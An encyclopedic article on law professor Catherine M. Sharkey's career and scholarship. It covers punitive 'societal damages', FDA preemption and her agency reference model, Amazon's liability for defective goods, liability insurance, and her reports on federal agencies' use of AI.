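# Catherine M. Sharkey: career and work on tort law, federal agencies and AI

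## Education, academic posts and early work on punitive damages

Catherine M. Sharkey is an American legal scholar and the Segal Family Professor of Regulatory Law and Policy at New York University School of Law. She writes about tort law and how it works alongside federal regulation. She has written about liability for AI since 2024 and advises the American Law Institute on its project about civil liability for AI. The institute is a private body whose restatements of the law many judges follow.

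Sharkey studied economics at Yale and graduated summa cum laude in 1992. In her senior year she took a semester off from classes to study the bail bond system in New Haven, in which courts set a detainee's bail and bondsmen put it up for a fee that they set themselves. She collected data from bail commission records and interviewed bondsmen. According to NYU Law's 2007 profile *Introducing Catherine Sharkey*, she found that courts set higher bail for Black and Hispanic men and that the bondsmen softened this discrimination. The study won Yale's prize for the best original economics thesis. Ian Ayres and Joel Waldfogel developed it further in "A Market Test for Race Discrimination in Bail Setting", which the *Stanford Law Review* published in 1994.

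She went on to Magdalen College, Oxford, as a Rhodes Scholar and took an MSc in economics for development, with distinction, in 1994. She found economics too theoretical and turned to law, partly under the influence of Richard Posner and others who applied economic analysis to legal problems. She received her JD in 1997 from Yale Law School, where she was executive editor of the *Yale Law Journal*. Guido Calabresi taught her there, and she clerked for him on the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit before clerking for Justice David Souter at the Supreme Court in 1998–99. When Souter interviewed her, Calabresi told him that he had just sent in a short opinion she had drafted and, for the first time, had not changed a word.

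Sharkey next practised as an appellate litigator in the New York office of the law firm Mayer Brown. She was first a research fellow at Columbia Law School, then an associate professor by late 2003 and a professor by the time she left. She visited NYU in 2006–07 and joined its faculty in the fall of 2007, as the school announced in *Sharkey joins the Law School faculty*. The Harvard Law Review's *Catherine M. Sharkey*, a biographical note from 2016 or later, lists her as NYU's Crystal Eastman Professor of Law. She had moved to the Segal chair there by January 2023, though some online biographies still give the older title.

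Her honours include a Guggenheim Fellowship for 2011–12, which she used for work on preemption (the rule that federal law displaces conflicting state law), and the American Bar Association's Robert B. McKay Law Professor Award in 2023. The award is named after a former dean of NYU Law, and the school's announcement, *Catherine Sharkey receives Robert B. McKay Law Professor Award* (2023), gives his name correctly. Two later notices, NYU Law's *Catherine Sharkey wins lifetime achievement award in field of tort law* and the American Law Institute's *Catherine Sharkey Named 2026 Recipient of the Prosser Award* (2025), misprint it as "Robert M. McKay".

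The torts section of the Association of American Law Schools gives the Prosser Award for lifetime work on torts. When Sharkey received it, Calabresi, an earlier winner, called her "the leading scholar who presents torts as a public law subject". Martha Chamallas, another winner, emphasized instead that deterrence in Sharkey's version of law and economics is meant to spare victims loss and suffering as well as to promote efficiency.

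### Tort law and the cheapest cost avoider

Under tort law, an injured person can sue whoever caused the injury. In the United States, state courts make most of this law, case by case. A plaintiff who wins normally receives compensatory damages, a sum that covers the loss. Products liability, a part of tort law, holds makers and sellers responsible for harm from defective products. Lawyers distinguish three kinds of defect.

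An electric space heater can have a manufacturing, design or warning defect. If a worker miswires one unit, so that it departs from the maker's plan, that unit has a manufacturing defect. If every unit follows the plan, but the plan leaves out a switch to cut the power when the heater tips over, the heater may have a design defect. Courts usually decide this by weighing the design's risks against its benefits, which is called the risk-utility test. If the maker fails to tell buyers to keep the heater away from curtains, the product has a warning defect.

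Calabresi's economic approach to accidents, which Sharkey learned as his student and clerk, also involves identifying who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, a party he called the cheapest cost avoider. Suppose a company sells 10,000 heaters without the switch, and ten of them tip over and cause fires costing $50,000 each, for a total of $500,000. Fitting the switch would have cost $6 a heater, or $60,000 in all. Buyers could have prevented the same fires by never leaving their heaters unattended, but the time and trouble would have cost them perhaps $30 each, or $300,000 in all. The company is therefore the cheapest cost avoider. If it has to pay for the fires, it will fit the switch because $60,000 is less than $500,000. If buyers bear the loss instead, careful ones will together spend up to $300,000 in time and trouble to prevent fires that the company could have prevented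 for $60,000.

This reasoning assumes that victims sue, but often they don't. If only one burned owner in ten sues, the company pays $50,000, and leaving out the switch becomes cheaper.

Punitive damages, money beyond the plaintiff's own loss, can close the gap. The economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell proposed a multiplier that sets total damages at *H*/*p*, where *H* is the harm and *p* is the chance that the wrongdoer has to pay for it. In the heater case that is $50,000 divided by one tenth, or $500,000, and the company again faces the full cost of its design. But the one owner who sued now receives $450,000 more than she lost, which is the amount the other nine owners lost together.

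### Compensation for people outside the courtroom

In *Punitive Damages as Societal Damages*, Sharkey (2003) in effect asked courts and legislatures who should receive that $450,000. Courts justify punitive damages as retribution and deterrence, and neither purpose depends on who receives the money. Many judges had come to accept the plaintiff's windfall as a side effect. Sharkey argued that punitive awards were already compensating, crudely, for harm to people who were not in court, though the law did not acknowledge this purpose. She proposed to separate this part of the award, call it compensatory societal damages, and pay it to those people. Punishment in the strict sense would remain for wrongs that a defendant aims at one person, such as battery.

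Some of her best evidence that the hidden component exists comes from the arithmetic in *BMW v. Gore*. An Alabama buyer sued because BMW had sold him a repainted car as new. The jury put his loss at $4,000 and awarded $4 million in punitive damages, close to $4,000 for each of the 983 cars affected across the country. The buyer had argued for the sum on this basis. The Alabama Supreme Court halved the award, and the US Supreme Court overturned the reduced award, in part because it punished sales outside Alabama that were lawful where they took place. On remand, the Alabama court set the award at $50,000, close to the $56,000 that would represent $4,000 for each of the 14 cars sold in the state. The Alabama judges did not explain their figure, so this second match is only suggestive.

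The article's main illustration is Debra Ciraolo's suit against New York City. Two corrections officers strip-searched Ciraolo and searched her body cavities under a city policy of searching every arrestee, with or without grounds for suspicion, which violated the Fourth Amendment. A jury awarded her $19,645 in compensation and $5 million in punitive damages. City records showed that about 65,000 arrestees had gone through the same search. Sharkey calculated that, at nearly $20,000 each, the total harm came to more than $1 billion. The appeals court vacated the $5 million award because cities are immune from punitive damages. In a separate opinion, Calabresi, a judge on that court, described part of what juries award in such cases as "socially compensatory damages", meant to make society whole. Sharkey built on his suggestion by asking where the money should go.

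The billion-dollar figure is based on one jury's valuation of one search, which Sharkey conceded was open to dispute. A later class action, a single suit on behalf of many other people with similar claims, gives some reason to doubt the figure. According to a *New York Times* headline that Sharkey cites, the city paid $50 million for 50,000 searches, or about $1,000 a person, a twentieth of what the jury gave Ciraolo.

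The class action is also relevant to an objection Sharkey addressed, that the first jury need not award damages on behalf of other victims because they will sue once the first plaintiff wins. She answered that victims of humiliating wrongs often don't sue even when the law is clearly on their side. In this case a great many victims did get paid, but only through a class action.

Sharkey called people like Ciraolo's fellow arrestees "absent plaintiffs", meaning people with valid claims of their own who have not sued. She also considered people whose injuries would not support a lawsuit. In her example, a man at a Nebraska truck stop harassed an assistant manager, Mary Howard, and directed similar gestures and jokes at four other women. Howard sued alone and won $3,000 in all. Sharkey suggested that a jury that had already heard about the other women might assess damages for them too, but admitted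 that this was far more controversial. A third category is diffuse harm to a group or to society at large, where nobody can identify the individual victims.

Sharkey's model for distributing punitive damages was Iowa's split-recovery statute. Eight states already had such statutes, which send part of a punitive award to a public fund. An Iowa jury must decide whether the defendant aimed its conduct specifically at the plaintiff. If so, the plaintiff keeps the whole punitive award. If not, the plaintiff receives at most a quarter, and the rest, after costs and fees, goes to a Civil Reparations Trust Fund that pays for legal help for the poor and for insurance assistance.

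Kevin Wilson, a meatpacking worker, won a slander case under this statute against his employer, IBP, and its nurse. The nurse had implied to a doctor that Wilson was faking a back injury. Other injured workers had received similar treatment. The Iowa Supreme Court set the punitive award at $2 million and gave Wilson $500,000 of it. The remaining $1.5 million, less attorneys' fees, went to the general fund, and none was set aside for Wilson's coworkers.

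Sharkey wanted to change that last step. The jury would assess the coworkers' losses, and the money would go into a fund that each of them could draw on instead of suing. To protect the defendant, she proposed what she called an ex post class action. The first phase of the trial would settle the individual plaintiff's claim. The second would deal with everyone else, under safeguards like those federal courts apply to class actions. For diffuse harms, legislatures could set up separate funds for particular kinds of wrong, so that money from an insurance fraud case, for example, would go towards remedying insurance fraud.

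Iowa's Supreme Court observed that administrators of the existing trust fund sometimes learned about awards from newspapers or television. Sharkey treated this as a fault in administration, not in the underlying idea. That is fair, but her version would be harder to administer, because administrators would have to find the victims as well as the money.

Richard Epstein, a torts scholar then at the University of Chicago, disliked the idea. Sharkey had sent him a draft without knowing him, and he telephoned and spent an hour on its faults. As she recalled to NYU Law, he told her she was taking everyone to hell without even a handbasket. Her article cites a criticism of class actions that Epstein had made in print. He wrote that combining many people's claims distorts the legal standard, making a court more likely to find discrimination where there probably was none. Sharkey granted that if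 people bring weak or opportunistic harassment claims, societal damages would make the problem worse. A jury that has just heard how a defendant treated dozens of people may well find it harder to judge the one claim before it. Her two-phase trial would partly address this problem, except when the plaintiff needs evidence about other victims to prove her own claim, as Howard did. Epstein later took Sharkey on as co-author of his torts casebook.

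### *Philip Morris v. Williams* and Sharkey's answer

A few months before the article appeared, the Supreme Court struck down a $145 million punitive award against the insurer State Farm, in a case where the plaintiffs were awarded $1 million in compensation. Their lawyer had asked the Utah jury to punish State Farm for its conduct across the country. Sharkey read the decision mainly as a limit on punishing conduct in other states, so a jury could still consider harm to other people in its own state.

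The next case, *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), tested the point. An Oregon jury found that Philip Morris had deceived Jesse Williams, a heavy smoker of Marlboros who had died, into believing that smoking was safe. It awarded his estate about $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. The estate's lawyer had asked the jurors to think of all the other Jesse Williamses in Oregon over the past 40 years. Although these victims were within the state, the U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back. Five justices, Souter among them, held that the Constitution's guarantee of due process forbids a state to punish a defendant for injuring people who are not parties to the case.

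Justice Breyer reasoned for the majority that a defendant cannot contest the claims of absent people, for instance by showing that a particular smoker knew the danger. He added that the trial will not normally establish how many victims there were or how badly each was hurt, so the jury has to guess. Jurors may still consider harm to others when they decide how reprehensible the defendant's conduct was, but they may not add to the punishment for it. Four justices dissented.

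The ruling left almost no legal room for the practice Sharkey had described in 2003, in which juries quietly count other people's injuries when setting punitive damages. It did not settle whether her proposal to replace that practice with open compensation was allowed. The Oregon trial judge had told the jury that punitive damages were not meant to compensate anyone, so the justices had no compensatory purpose to rule on.

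Sharkey made her case in a 2010 article, *Federal Incursions and State Defiance*, whose abstract the law firm Horvitz & Levy posted. She argued that state law defines the purpose of punitive damages and that no state had yet put forward a purpose other than retribution. In her view, the Supreme Court would find it hard to strike down a multiplier for certain torts, or a split-recovery scheme, if the legislature that enacted it declared its purpose to be societal compensation or deterrence.

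She has some support from Thomas Colby, who starts from the opposite view. He had argued in 2003 that punitive damages historically punished only the wrong to the individual plaintiff. But he concluded in *Clearing the Smoke from Philip Morris v. Williams* that the *Williams* decision leaves room for large awards above the plaintiff's loss, provided that they are meant to make defendants bear the full cost of their conduct and contain no element of punishment.

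Calling the damages compensatory rather than punitive does not answer every objection in Breyer's opinion, however. A company has as much reason to contest the claims of 65,000 absent people if it must compensate them as if it is being punished for harming them, and a jury without evidence about them is guessing in either case. The stronger reply is procedural, and Sharkey had begun to develop it with her two-phase trial. She returned to it in *The Future of Classwide Punitive Damages* (2013), arguing that a class action for punitive damages solves the due process problem because it makes the other victims part of the case. Her survey of recent decisions found that judges who see punitive damages as a matter between one plaintiff and one defendant tend to refuse such class actions, while those who see a societal purpose are more likely to allow them.

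In 2003 Sharkey presented compensation as a goal in its own right, alongside deterrence. Her 2021 book chapter, *Punitive Damages Transformed into Societal Damages*, puts deterrence first. She argues that courts talk about retribution when they are often deterring conduct that harms many people, especially conduct by corporations. Because the sum that deters a company will rarely equal what one plaintiff lost, she proposes societal damages funds to receive the difference. A legislature, a court or the parties to a settlement could create such a fund.

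## Federal preemption, online marketplaces and the prevention of harm

Around 2007 Sharkey turned from studying the size of damages to studying whether some injured people can sue at all. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews new drugs and many medical devices before companies may sell them. This review raises the question of whether a patient injured by a drug can still sue under state law because the warning was too weak, even though the FDA approved the drug and its label.

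The manufacturer's usual defence is preemption by federal law. It can defeat tort claims as well as state regulations, because having to pay damages for a weak warning puts pressure on a company to change it. Sometimes Congress writes preemption into a statute, which lawyers call express preemption. The medical device statute, for example, bars state requirements that differ from or add to federal ones. The prescription drug provisions contain no such clause, so a court has to decide whether preemption is implied, either because a company cannot obey both federal and state law or because the state claim would obstruct Congress's aims.

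As Sharkey observed in *Products Liability Preemption* (2008), Congress tends either to say nothing about tort claims or to enact one clause that seems to bar them and another that seems to preserve them. Some judges then presume that Congress meant to leave state law alone, but Sharkey wanted them to look at what the federal agency had done.

### The agency reference model

Suppose the FDA approves a painkiller that can cause stomach bleeding. Its reviewers consider and reject a stronger warning about bleeding because they expect it to frighten off patients who need the drug. Three years later, doctors begin to report liver failure, which nobody had seen in the trials. One patient sues over bleeding and another over liver failure, each claiming that the label should have carried a stronger warning.

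A judge who follows Sharkey's agency reference model first identifies the exact risk behind each claim. The judge then asks the FDA whether the claim would interfere with its work, but does not simply accept the answer. The judge gives the most weight to the record the FDA made when it approved the label. In the bleeding case, the record shows that the FDA weighed the risk and had a reason for not requiring more. A jury would be redoing that analysis, so the judge dismisses the claim. In the liver case, the record contains nothing about the risk. The judge lets the claim proceed because a verdict for the patient would not contradict any FDA decision.

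Sharkey (2008), in *What Riegel Portends for FDA Preemption of State Law Products Liability Claims*, argued that preemption should require evidence that the FDA had thoroughly weighed the risk, including any danger in a stronger warning. In her view, it is not enough that the FDA knew about the risk, but the agency need not have rejected the plaintiff's exact wording, since no agency can consider every possible label.

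She also opposed automatic deference to agencies. Under the *Chevron* doctrine of the time, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Sharkey preferred the older *Skidmore* standard, under which courts give an agency's view only as much weight as its reasoning justifies. An agency that had changed its position would have to explain why.

The model was partly descriptive, and in NYU Law's magazine, *The Law School 2008*, Sharkey offered it as a way to understand 16 years of Supreme Court decisions, in which the justices only sometimes explained how much they were deferring to agencies.

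### From *Riegel* to Roundup

*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) fits the model well. A balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery during a heart procedure. The FDA had granted the catheter premarket approval, which takes an average of 1,200 hours and requires the agency to weigh a device's probable benefits against its risks. The Supreme Court held, eight to one, that the device statute barred Riegel's claims. Twelve years earlier, in *Medtronic v. Lohr*, the Court had let a patient sue over a failed pacemaker part. The FDA had cleared that part through a review averaging 20 hours, in which it checks only whether a device is equivalent to one already on the market. The agency had told the manufacturer not to treat the clearance as an endorsement of the part's safety.

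Sharkey cared more about what the FDA did in its reviews than about how many hours they took. The agency had weighed risks against benefits for the catheter but not for the pacemaker part, so only the jury in *Riegel* would have repeated the agency's weighing. Justice Scalia drew this distinction at oral argument, but his opinion for the Court relied on the text of the statute. Only about a tenth of the relevant devices went through premarket approval, so the makers of the rest could still be sued after *Riegel*. This group later included most makers of AI devices.

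At the same oral argument, Justice Alito asked whether the FDA's file on a device would show which design features and risks the agency had considered. Medtronic's lawyer did not think so, and the government's lawyer objected that courts would have to make an "extensive and intrusive inquiry" into the FDA's work. Sharkey accepted that the inquiry could be a burden, but expected agencies to keep better records if courts demanded them.

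*Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) is a harder test. Diana Levine, a musician, lost her right forearm to gangrene after a clinician injected Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan and it entered an artery. She argued that the label should have steered clinicians to a drip, which is much safer. Nearly fifty years of letters between Wyeth and the FDA showed that the agency knew of the danger, but did not show why it had settled on the label. Writing before the decision, Sharkey thought the letters implied that the FDA had actively weighed the competing risks, but she did not want a court to rely on an inference. She suggested that the Supreme Court send the case back so that Vermont's courts could ask the FDA.

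The Court ruled for Levine instead, by six votes to three. An FDA regulation allows manufacturers to strengthen a warning before the agency approves the change, so Wyeth could have obeyed both federal and state law unless there was clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected the stronger warning. This test differs from Sharkey's. If the FDA weighs a risk and finds the existing warning adequate, yet would let a manufacturer add to it, her model points towards dismissing the patient's claim, while *Wyeth* allows it.

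*Wyeth* did support Sharkey's earlier criticism of how the FDA had adopted its position on preemption. In 2006 the agency declared, in the preamble to a rule on drug labels, that its approval of a label preempts conflicting state law. It had said the opposite when it proposed the rule, and it changed its position only after the public comment period had closed. This procedure was one of the Court's reasons for giving the preamble no weight.

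The Court came closer to her model in *Merck v. Albrecht* (2019). Hundreds of patients claimed that Merck had failed to warn them that its osteoporosis drug Fosamax could cause unusual thigh bone fractures. Merck had proposed a warning about "stress fractures", which the FDA rejected. The patients argued that the FDA had objected to that term, which suggests minor injuries, and would have accepted a better warning. The Court held that a judge, not a jury, must decide what such a refusal means. The manufacturer must show that it gave the FDA all the information that justified the warning and that the FDA told the company it would not approve that warning. Judges therefore have to study the exchange between company and agency, much as Sharkey had proposed. But they still ask whether the FDA would have refused the warning, and they need not ask the agency for its view.

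In *Monsanto v. Durnell*, John Durnell sued in Missouri over the lack of a cancer warning on the weedkiller Roundup. The Supreme Court ruled for Monsanto by seven votes to two on June 25, 2026, as NPR reported in *U.S. Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability* (2026). The law firm Wiley explains in *Supreme Court Reinforces EPA's Primary Role in Pesticide Labeling* (2026) that a claim fails if it depends on a missing health warning that the Environmental Protection Agency, after assessing the data on the product, had determined was unnecessary. This rule is very close to Sharkey's test, although the Court took it from an express clause in the pesticide statute.

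Durnell had also relied on *Loper Bright*, the 2024 decision that ended *Chevron* deference. In a hostile commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation, Andrews (2026) describes Durnell's argument as an attack on all preemption that depends on an agency's expert judgment. The argument applies less to Sharkey's model than to most, because she had never asked courts to defer automatically to agencies.

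### Whether agencies can be trusted

Critics doubt that agencies deserve so much influence. The Center for Progressive Reform's *The Omniscient Agency Myth* (2008) points out that a manufacturer knows its product best and is far better placed to foresee problems, while regulators often lack the resources to act even on what they know. Sharkey's model partly allows for this, because a suit goes ahead if the FDA missed the risk and so never weighed it. The model helps less when the FDA weighed the risk using poor data.

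Buzbee (2012) is more worried about pressure from industry and politicians, and notes that agencies often claimed broad power to displace state law without first inviting comment. The FDA's record supports this. Under President Clinton, it told the Supreme Court that approving a device did not displace tort claims. In 2004, under President George W. Bush, it told an appeals court the opposite, with little explanation beyond saying it had done "further analysis".

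The FDA also argued that lawsuits would lead manufacturers to warn too much, so that doctors would overlook the warnings that mattered. Senator Edward Kennedy asked for examples of manufacturers that had harmed public health by using the FDA's procedure to add a warning. The agency gave four, but in three of them it had itself required a stronger warning.

Sharkey herself cited these episodes as reasons for courts to demand evidence. She thought an agency was far more likely to distort matters in a legal brief written to justify an old decision than in the record of its original review, but she conceded that it might manipulate that record too. Her model offers little protection against a review that industry has already influenced.

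Sharkey's *Inside Agency Preemption* (2012) examined how five federal agencies had responded to a memorandum from President Obama on preemption, and proposed ways to improve agencies' decisions before they reached a court. Each agency would create a "home" for considering the states' interests, check the facts behind any claim that state law interfered with federal regulation, and notify state attorneys general. Outsiders would review its procedures. Bexis (2011), writing on a blog for defence lawyers, reported that she wanted the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews major rules for the White House, to coordinate consultation with the states. The office might catch a badly supported claim, but it would be unlikely to stop a reversal that the president wanted.

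Epstein, her casebook co-author, attacked the model from the other side: he favours field preemption, under which federal regulation of a subject leaves no room for state claims. In a passage that the consumer group Public Citizen posted, Sharkey attributes this partly to his objections to the growth of tort liability since the 1960s. Someone who thinks tort law is full of errors could see displacing it entirely as a remedy.

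### Preventing harm or redressing wrongs

Sharkey's approach to preemption makes most sense if tort suits serve much the same purpose as regulation. A jury that finds a warning too weak is then repeating or correcting the FDA's judgment about risk. But if the purpose of a suit is to give a patient redress from a company that wronged her, the FDA's approval is much less relevant.

John Goldberg of Harvard and Benjamin Zipursky of Fordham defend the idea of redress in their book *Recognizing Wrongs* (2020). In their account, each tort forbids people to injure others in a particular way and gives everyone a right not to suffer that injury. A victim can hold the wrongdoer accountable in court. This explains features of tort law that are puzzling if its only purpose is prevention. A careless driver who hits nobody is as dangerous as one who hits a pedestrian, yet only the pedestrian can sue, and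 she can sue only the driver who hit her. Goldberg and Zipursky say their theory also explains the constitutional limits on punitive damages.

In *Modern Tort Law*, a review of the book, Sharkey (2021) objected that the book does not tell a judge what counts as a wrong. That matters little for battery, but in a new kind of case the court has to decide what counts as one. She thought judges needed a principle from outside the list of established wrongs, and that they had one in products liability, where they look for the cheapest cost avoider.

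Her leading example was *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019). Navy sailors had developed cancer after exposure to asbestos on ships. Companies had supplied equipment that needed asbestos parts, but not the parts themselves. The Supreme Court held that the equipment makers had a duty to warn, and Justice Kavanaugh reasoned that they would often be better placed to warn than the parts makers. Justice Gorsuch, dissenting, thought the parts makers understood the risks best. Sharkey (2024) reads even the dissent as a search for the cheapest cost avoider.

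Goldberg and Zipursky (2021), in *Thoroughly Modern Tort Theory*, drew the opposite lesson. They argued that a principle both sides can invoke does not decide the case, and that neither justice had compared costs. They preferred to reason from duties that the law already recognizes. They compared the equipment makers to a doctor who prescribes a diet alongside a medicine and overlooks the patient's allergy to one of the foods. The doctor is responsible for the advice even though someone else sold the food.

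They also described fathers who sue therapists. In a typical case, a woman in recovered-memory therapy comes to believe that her father abused her, the police investigate and find too little evidence, and the father blames the therapist's methods. If he is innocent, the therapist looks like the cheapest cost avoider. Most courts still reject his claim. Goldberg and Zipursky agree with the courts because a duty to the father would conflict with the therapist's loyalty to the patient.

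An economist could answer that such liability would make therapists too cautious with patients who really were abused, and that the calculation should include this effect. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the calculation harder for a court to carry out, which was Goldberg and Zipursky's other complaint. Calabresi himself agreed with Sharkey only in part. In *On Tort Law's Dualisms*, Calabresi and Smith (2022) thought that both camps had missed something, because tort law both redresses private wrongs and works as public regulation.

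### *Loomis v. Amazon*

Online marketplaces were a new test for product liability law. Kisha Loomis bought a hoverboard on Amazon from a seller called TurnUpUp. It caught fire while charging in her bedroom, and she injured her hand and foot putting it out, according to Quimbee's *Loomis v. Amazon.com LLC*. She sued Amazon under strict liability, which makes sellers pay for injuries from defective products even if they were careful. Amazon argued that it was neither the manufacturer nor the seller, and the trial court ruled in its favor.

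Many courts had defined a seller as someone who transfers legal title, or ownership. Ownership of the hoverboard passed directly from TurnUpUp to Loomis, so Amazon was not a seller under this test, even though it ran the website, took the payment and deducted its fees before passing on the rest.

In *Holding Amazon Liable as a Seller of Defective Goods* (2020), Sharkey argued that courts should ask who could best prevent accidents caused by defective products. A buyer cannot see inside a battery, for example. The manufacturer could make it safer, but many foreign manufacturers and sellers are hard to find or have no money to pay damages, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter them. Amazon can vet sellers, receives customer complaints and can remove dangerous products. It also requires sellers to cover its losses from claims, so it can pass the cost back to those it can find.

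On April 26, 2021, the California Court of Appeal let Loomis's claim proceed. Sharkey (2023), in *The Irresistible Simplicity of Preventing Harm*, singled out a separate opinion by Justice John Wiley. Wiley emphasized Amazon's influence over the safety of what it offers and wrote that modern tort law aims to "minimize the social costs of accidents".

It is less clear how cheaply Amazon can prevent them. The company said that its software had blocked three billion items in 2018. Yet Sharkey recounts that in 2019 *Wall Street Journal* reporters found at least 157 items on sale that Amazon said it had banned. Within two weeks after Amazon began removing or altering these listings, at least 130 items with the same violations were back. Amazon may not have been trying hard enough, in which case liability would give it a reason to try harder. But policing so many sellers may also cost more than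 Sharkey's argument assumes.

Other courts were divided. In 2019 one federal appeals court relied on who held title to reject a claim over a headlamp that started a fire and caused more than $300,000 in damage. Another ruled that Amazon was not the seller of a different hoverboard that had caught fire, because it had neither chosen to offer the product nor set its price. Ohio's highest court sided with Amazon in 2020, and the Texas Supreme Court did so in 2021.

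A third federal appeals court had been the first to allow a strict liability claim against Amazon, in 2019. A retractable dog leash had blinded the plaintiff in one eye. The full court later referred the question to Pennsylvania's highest court, but Amazon settled before that court could answer. In 2020, a California appeals court held that Amazon could be liable for an exploding laptop battery that it had stored and shipped. *Loomis* later went further, because the seller in that case had handled the shipping.

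Someone who sees tort law as redress could reach the same result in *Loomis* because, as Sharkey herself points out in her article, shoppers deal with Amazon directly and reasonably expect it to vet what appears on its site. A company that invites this trust arguably wrongs a customer when the product burns her. Goldberg and Zipursky explain part of products liability this way, as a broken assurance that a product is safe.

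### Who pays: liability insurance

In most American tort cases the defendant has insurance, so an insurer pays much of the money. Sharkey and Kenneth Abraham, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argued in *The Glaring Gap in Tort Theory* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2024) that theorists of every school had failed to take proper account of this.

Insurance affects whether anyone sues. Corporate Board Member's *What's Really Behind America's Tidal Wave Of Lawsuits?* summarizes the argument that most individuals and small businesses could not pay a large award themselves, so lawyers would have little reason to sue them if they were uninsured. Insurance also influences settlements, appeals and even what the law requires. In a lecture that Western Law's *Catherine Sharkey on Tort Liability and Insurance* (2024) describes, Sharkey discussed a California decision that extended an employer's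 duty to members of workers' households after workers carried asbestos fibres home. She thought the availability of insurance had been pivotal. She also argued that many wrongs became grounds for a lawsuit only because people could insure against them. If she is right, Goldberg and Zipursky cannot fully explain tort law's list of wrongs without insurance.

Insurance also complicates the case for prevention. The heater company described earlier fits safety switches only because it would otherwise pay for the fires. If an insurer pays for the fires and charges the same premium with or without the switches, the company saves money by leaving them out. It then has a reason to fit them only if the insurer charges more to cover heaters without switches or refuses to cover those heaters.

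Abraham and Sharkey want judges to consider evidence about whether a risk is insurable. Some judges already guess at this when they decide how far a duty should extend. Sharkey admits that hearing evidence could produce a battle of experts over the details of insurance.

Sharkey and Abraham maintain that insurance has a place in both rights-based and consequence-based theories, according to the Yale Law Journal. A later article, *Tort Law in a World of Scarce Compensatory Resources*, takes up their challenge but argues that limited money for compensating victims does not mean courts should spend it in the most efficient way. A court might instead limit claims for minor harms so that enough remains for the people with the worst injuries.

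## How Sharkey came to study AI: federal agencies and medical devices

Sharkey's work on preemption depends on knowing how agencies reach their decisions. By 2020 she was also studying how they use AI, four years before she wrote about who should pay for the harm it causes. She wrote *Government by Algorithm* (2020) with David Freeman Engstrom, Daniel Ho and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, in a team from Stanford and NYU. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies how agencies work and recommends improvements, commissioned the report. A reviewer for Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend new scholarship, welcomed it because earlier research had covered only a handful of agencies.

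### How federal agencies use AI

The team canvassed 142 federal departments, agencies and sub-agencies and found 157 uses of AI at 64 (45 percent) of them. According to Route Fifty's *Where to find AI in federal agencies* (2020), the Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs had the most, with 12, followed by the Securities and Exchange Commission with 10 and NASA with 9. About 80 uses involved research, analysis and monitoring, about 55 involved enforcement, and about 35 involved services to the public. Some uses fell into more than one category.

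Engstrom and colleagues also asked how these tools fit with administrative law. Courts can strike down an agency's decision as arbitrary if the agency cannot give good reasons for it. If an agency denies a disability claim because of a model's score that nobody at the agency can explain, the claimant has little to argue against and a judge has little to review. Engstrom and colleagues wanted agencies to build their own technical expertise. They also suggested that an agency adopting a new tool should have its staff decide a random sample of cases without it and compare the results.

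Orey reports in *Lex Machina* that Sharkey has served since 2021 on ACUS's Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence in Federal Agencies, which helps agencies improve how they use AI. She is also a senior fellow of ACUS.

### Reviewing old rules with AI

Federal agencies publish thousands of new regulations a year, and old ones stay in force until somebody changes them. Executive orders require agencies to go over their existing rules periodically to decide which need another look, a process called retrospective review. In NYU Law's December 2023 interview *Better Government Through AI?*, Sharkey said that this work takes a lot of labour and that agencies would rather spend their limited resources on protecting health, safety or the environment.

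The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) asked Sharkey whether AI could take over some of the work of reviewing existing agency rules. She alone wrote the resulting report, *Algorithmic Tools in Retrospective Review of Agency Rules*, and interviewed nearly 50 officials, industry representatives and others for it, according to NYU Law (2023).

Sharkey concentrated on four projects, listed in The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence for Retrospective Regulatory Review*. The Department of Health and Human Services had run a pilot in 2019 called "AI for Deregulation". The Department of Defense used AI to help people understand its large network of rules. The Department of Transportation also had a project, and the General Services Administration, which provides shared services to other agencies, worked on another with the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid.

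Sharkey found that AI might already be able to handle what she called housekeeping. For example, a rule might tell clinics to report by fax and cite a section that the agency has since renumbered. Software can find the broken citation, and an official can confirm the mistake in a minute. Software can also flag the word "fax", but it cannot settle whether the rule is obsolete, because some rural clinics may still depend on fax machines. Fox News quotes Sharkey's report on this difficulty: "A regulation might be old, but is it obsolete?" She thought that whether a rule is too complex or burdensome was arguably a completely subjective question.

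Most of the people she interviewed from groups affected by regulation thought that AI could at best flag rules for a person to review. Two doubted even that, because the meaning of a rule depends heavily on context and on the agency's experience. They added that the first Trump administration's use of AI to deregulate may have "poisoned the well", making agencies reluctant to try it for anything else.

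Cost is another obstacle. The software needs machine-readable rules, and a small agency may not be able to afford to convert its own. Sharkey suggested that departments with more resources develop tools and share them.

On June 15, 2023, ACUS adopted *Using Algorithmic Tools in Retrospective Review of Agency Rules*, a recommendation based on her report. It encouraged agencies to consider using AI to find outdated or redundant rules, typographical errors and wrong cross-references. ACUS said agencies should train their staff, check the output carefully and tell the public when they use such a tool. If the output influences a new rule, the agency should explain how. ACUS also asked agencies to consider open-source tools, which Sharkey favours because they keep an agency from depending on one vendor.

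The recommendation does not cover using AI to identify rules that an agency should modify, strengthen or eliminate to serve a statute better or reduce burdens. ACUS thought the risks and benefits of this use were still unclear. This use is hard to exclude in practice, because a rule that software labels as outdated is an obvious candidate for repeal.

Federal use of AI has grown quickly since then. The *Washington Post* counted nearly 3,000 uses at 29 agencies in 2025, over 75 percent more than in 2024, according to Revolving Door Project, a campaign group. The group also says the second Trump administration is keen to use AI to cut regulations, staff and contracts. Democracy Forward, another opponent of the administration, questions whether AI can identify the regulations that a statute requires, which an agency cannot lawfully repeal.

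Sharkey's remarks in the 2023 interview predate these efforts but apply to them. She said that agencies must put proposed rules out for public comment and may later have to defend their reasons and process before a judge, so she expected agencies that used AI in rulemaking to need tools they could explain. An agency normally has to follow the same procedure to repeal a rule, so an agency that relied on an unexplained list from a model would be open to challenge.

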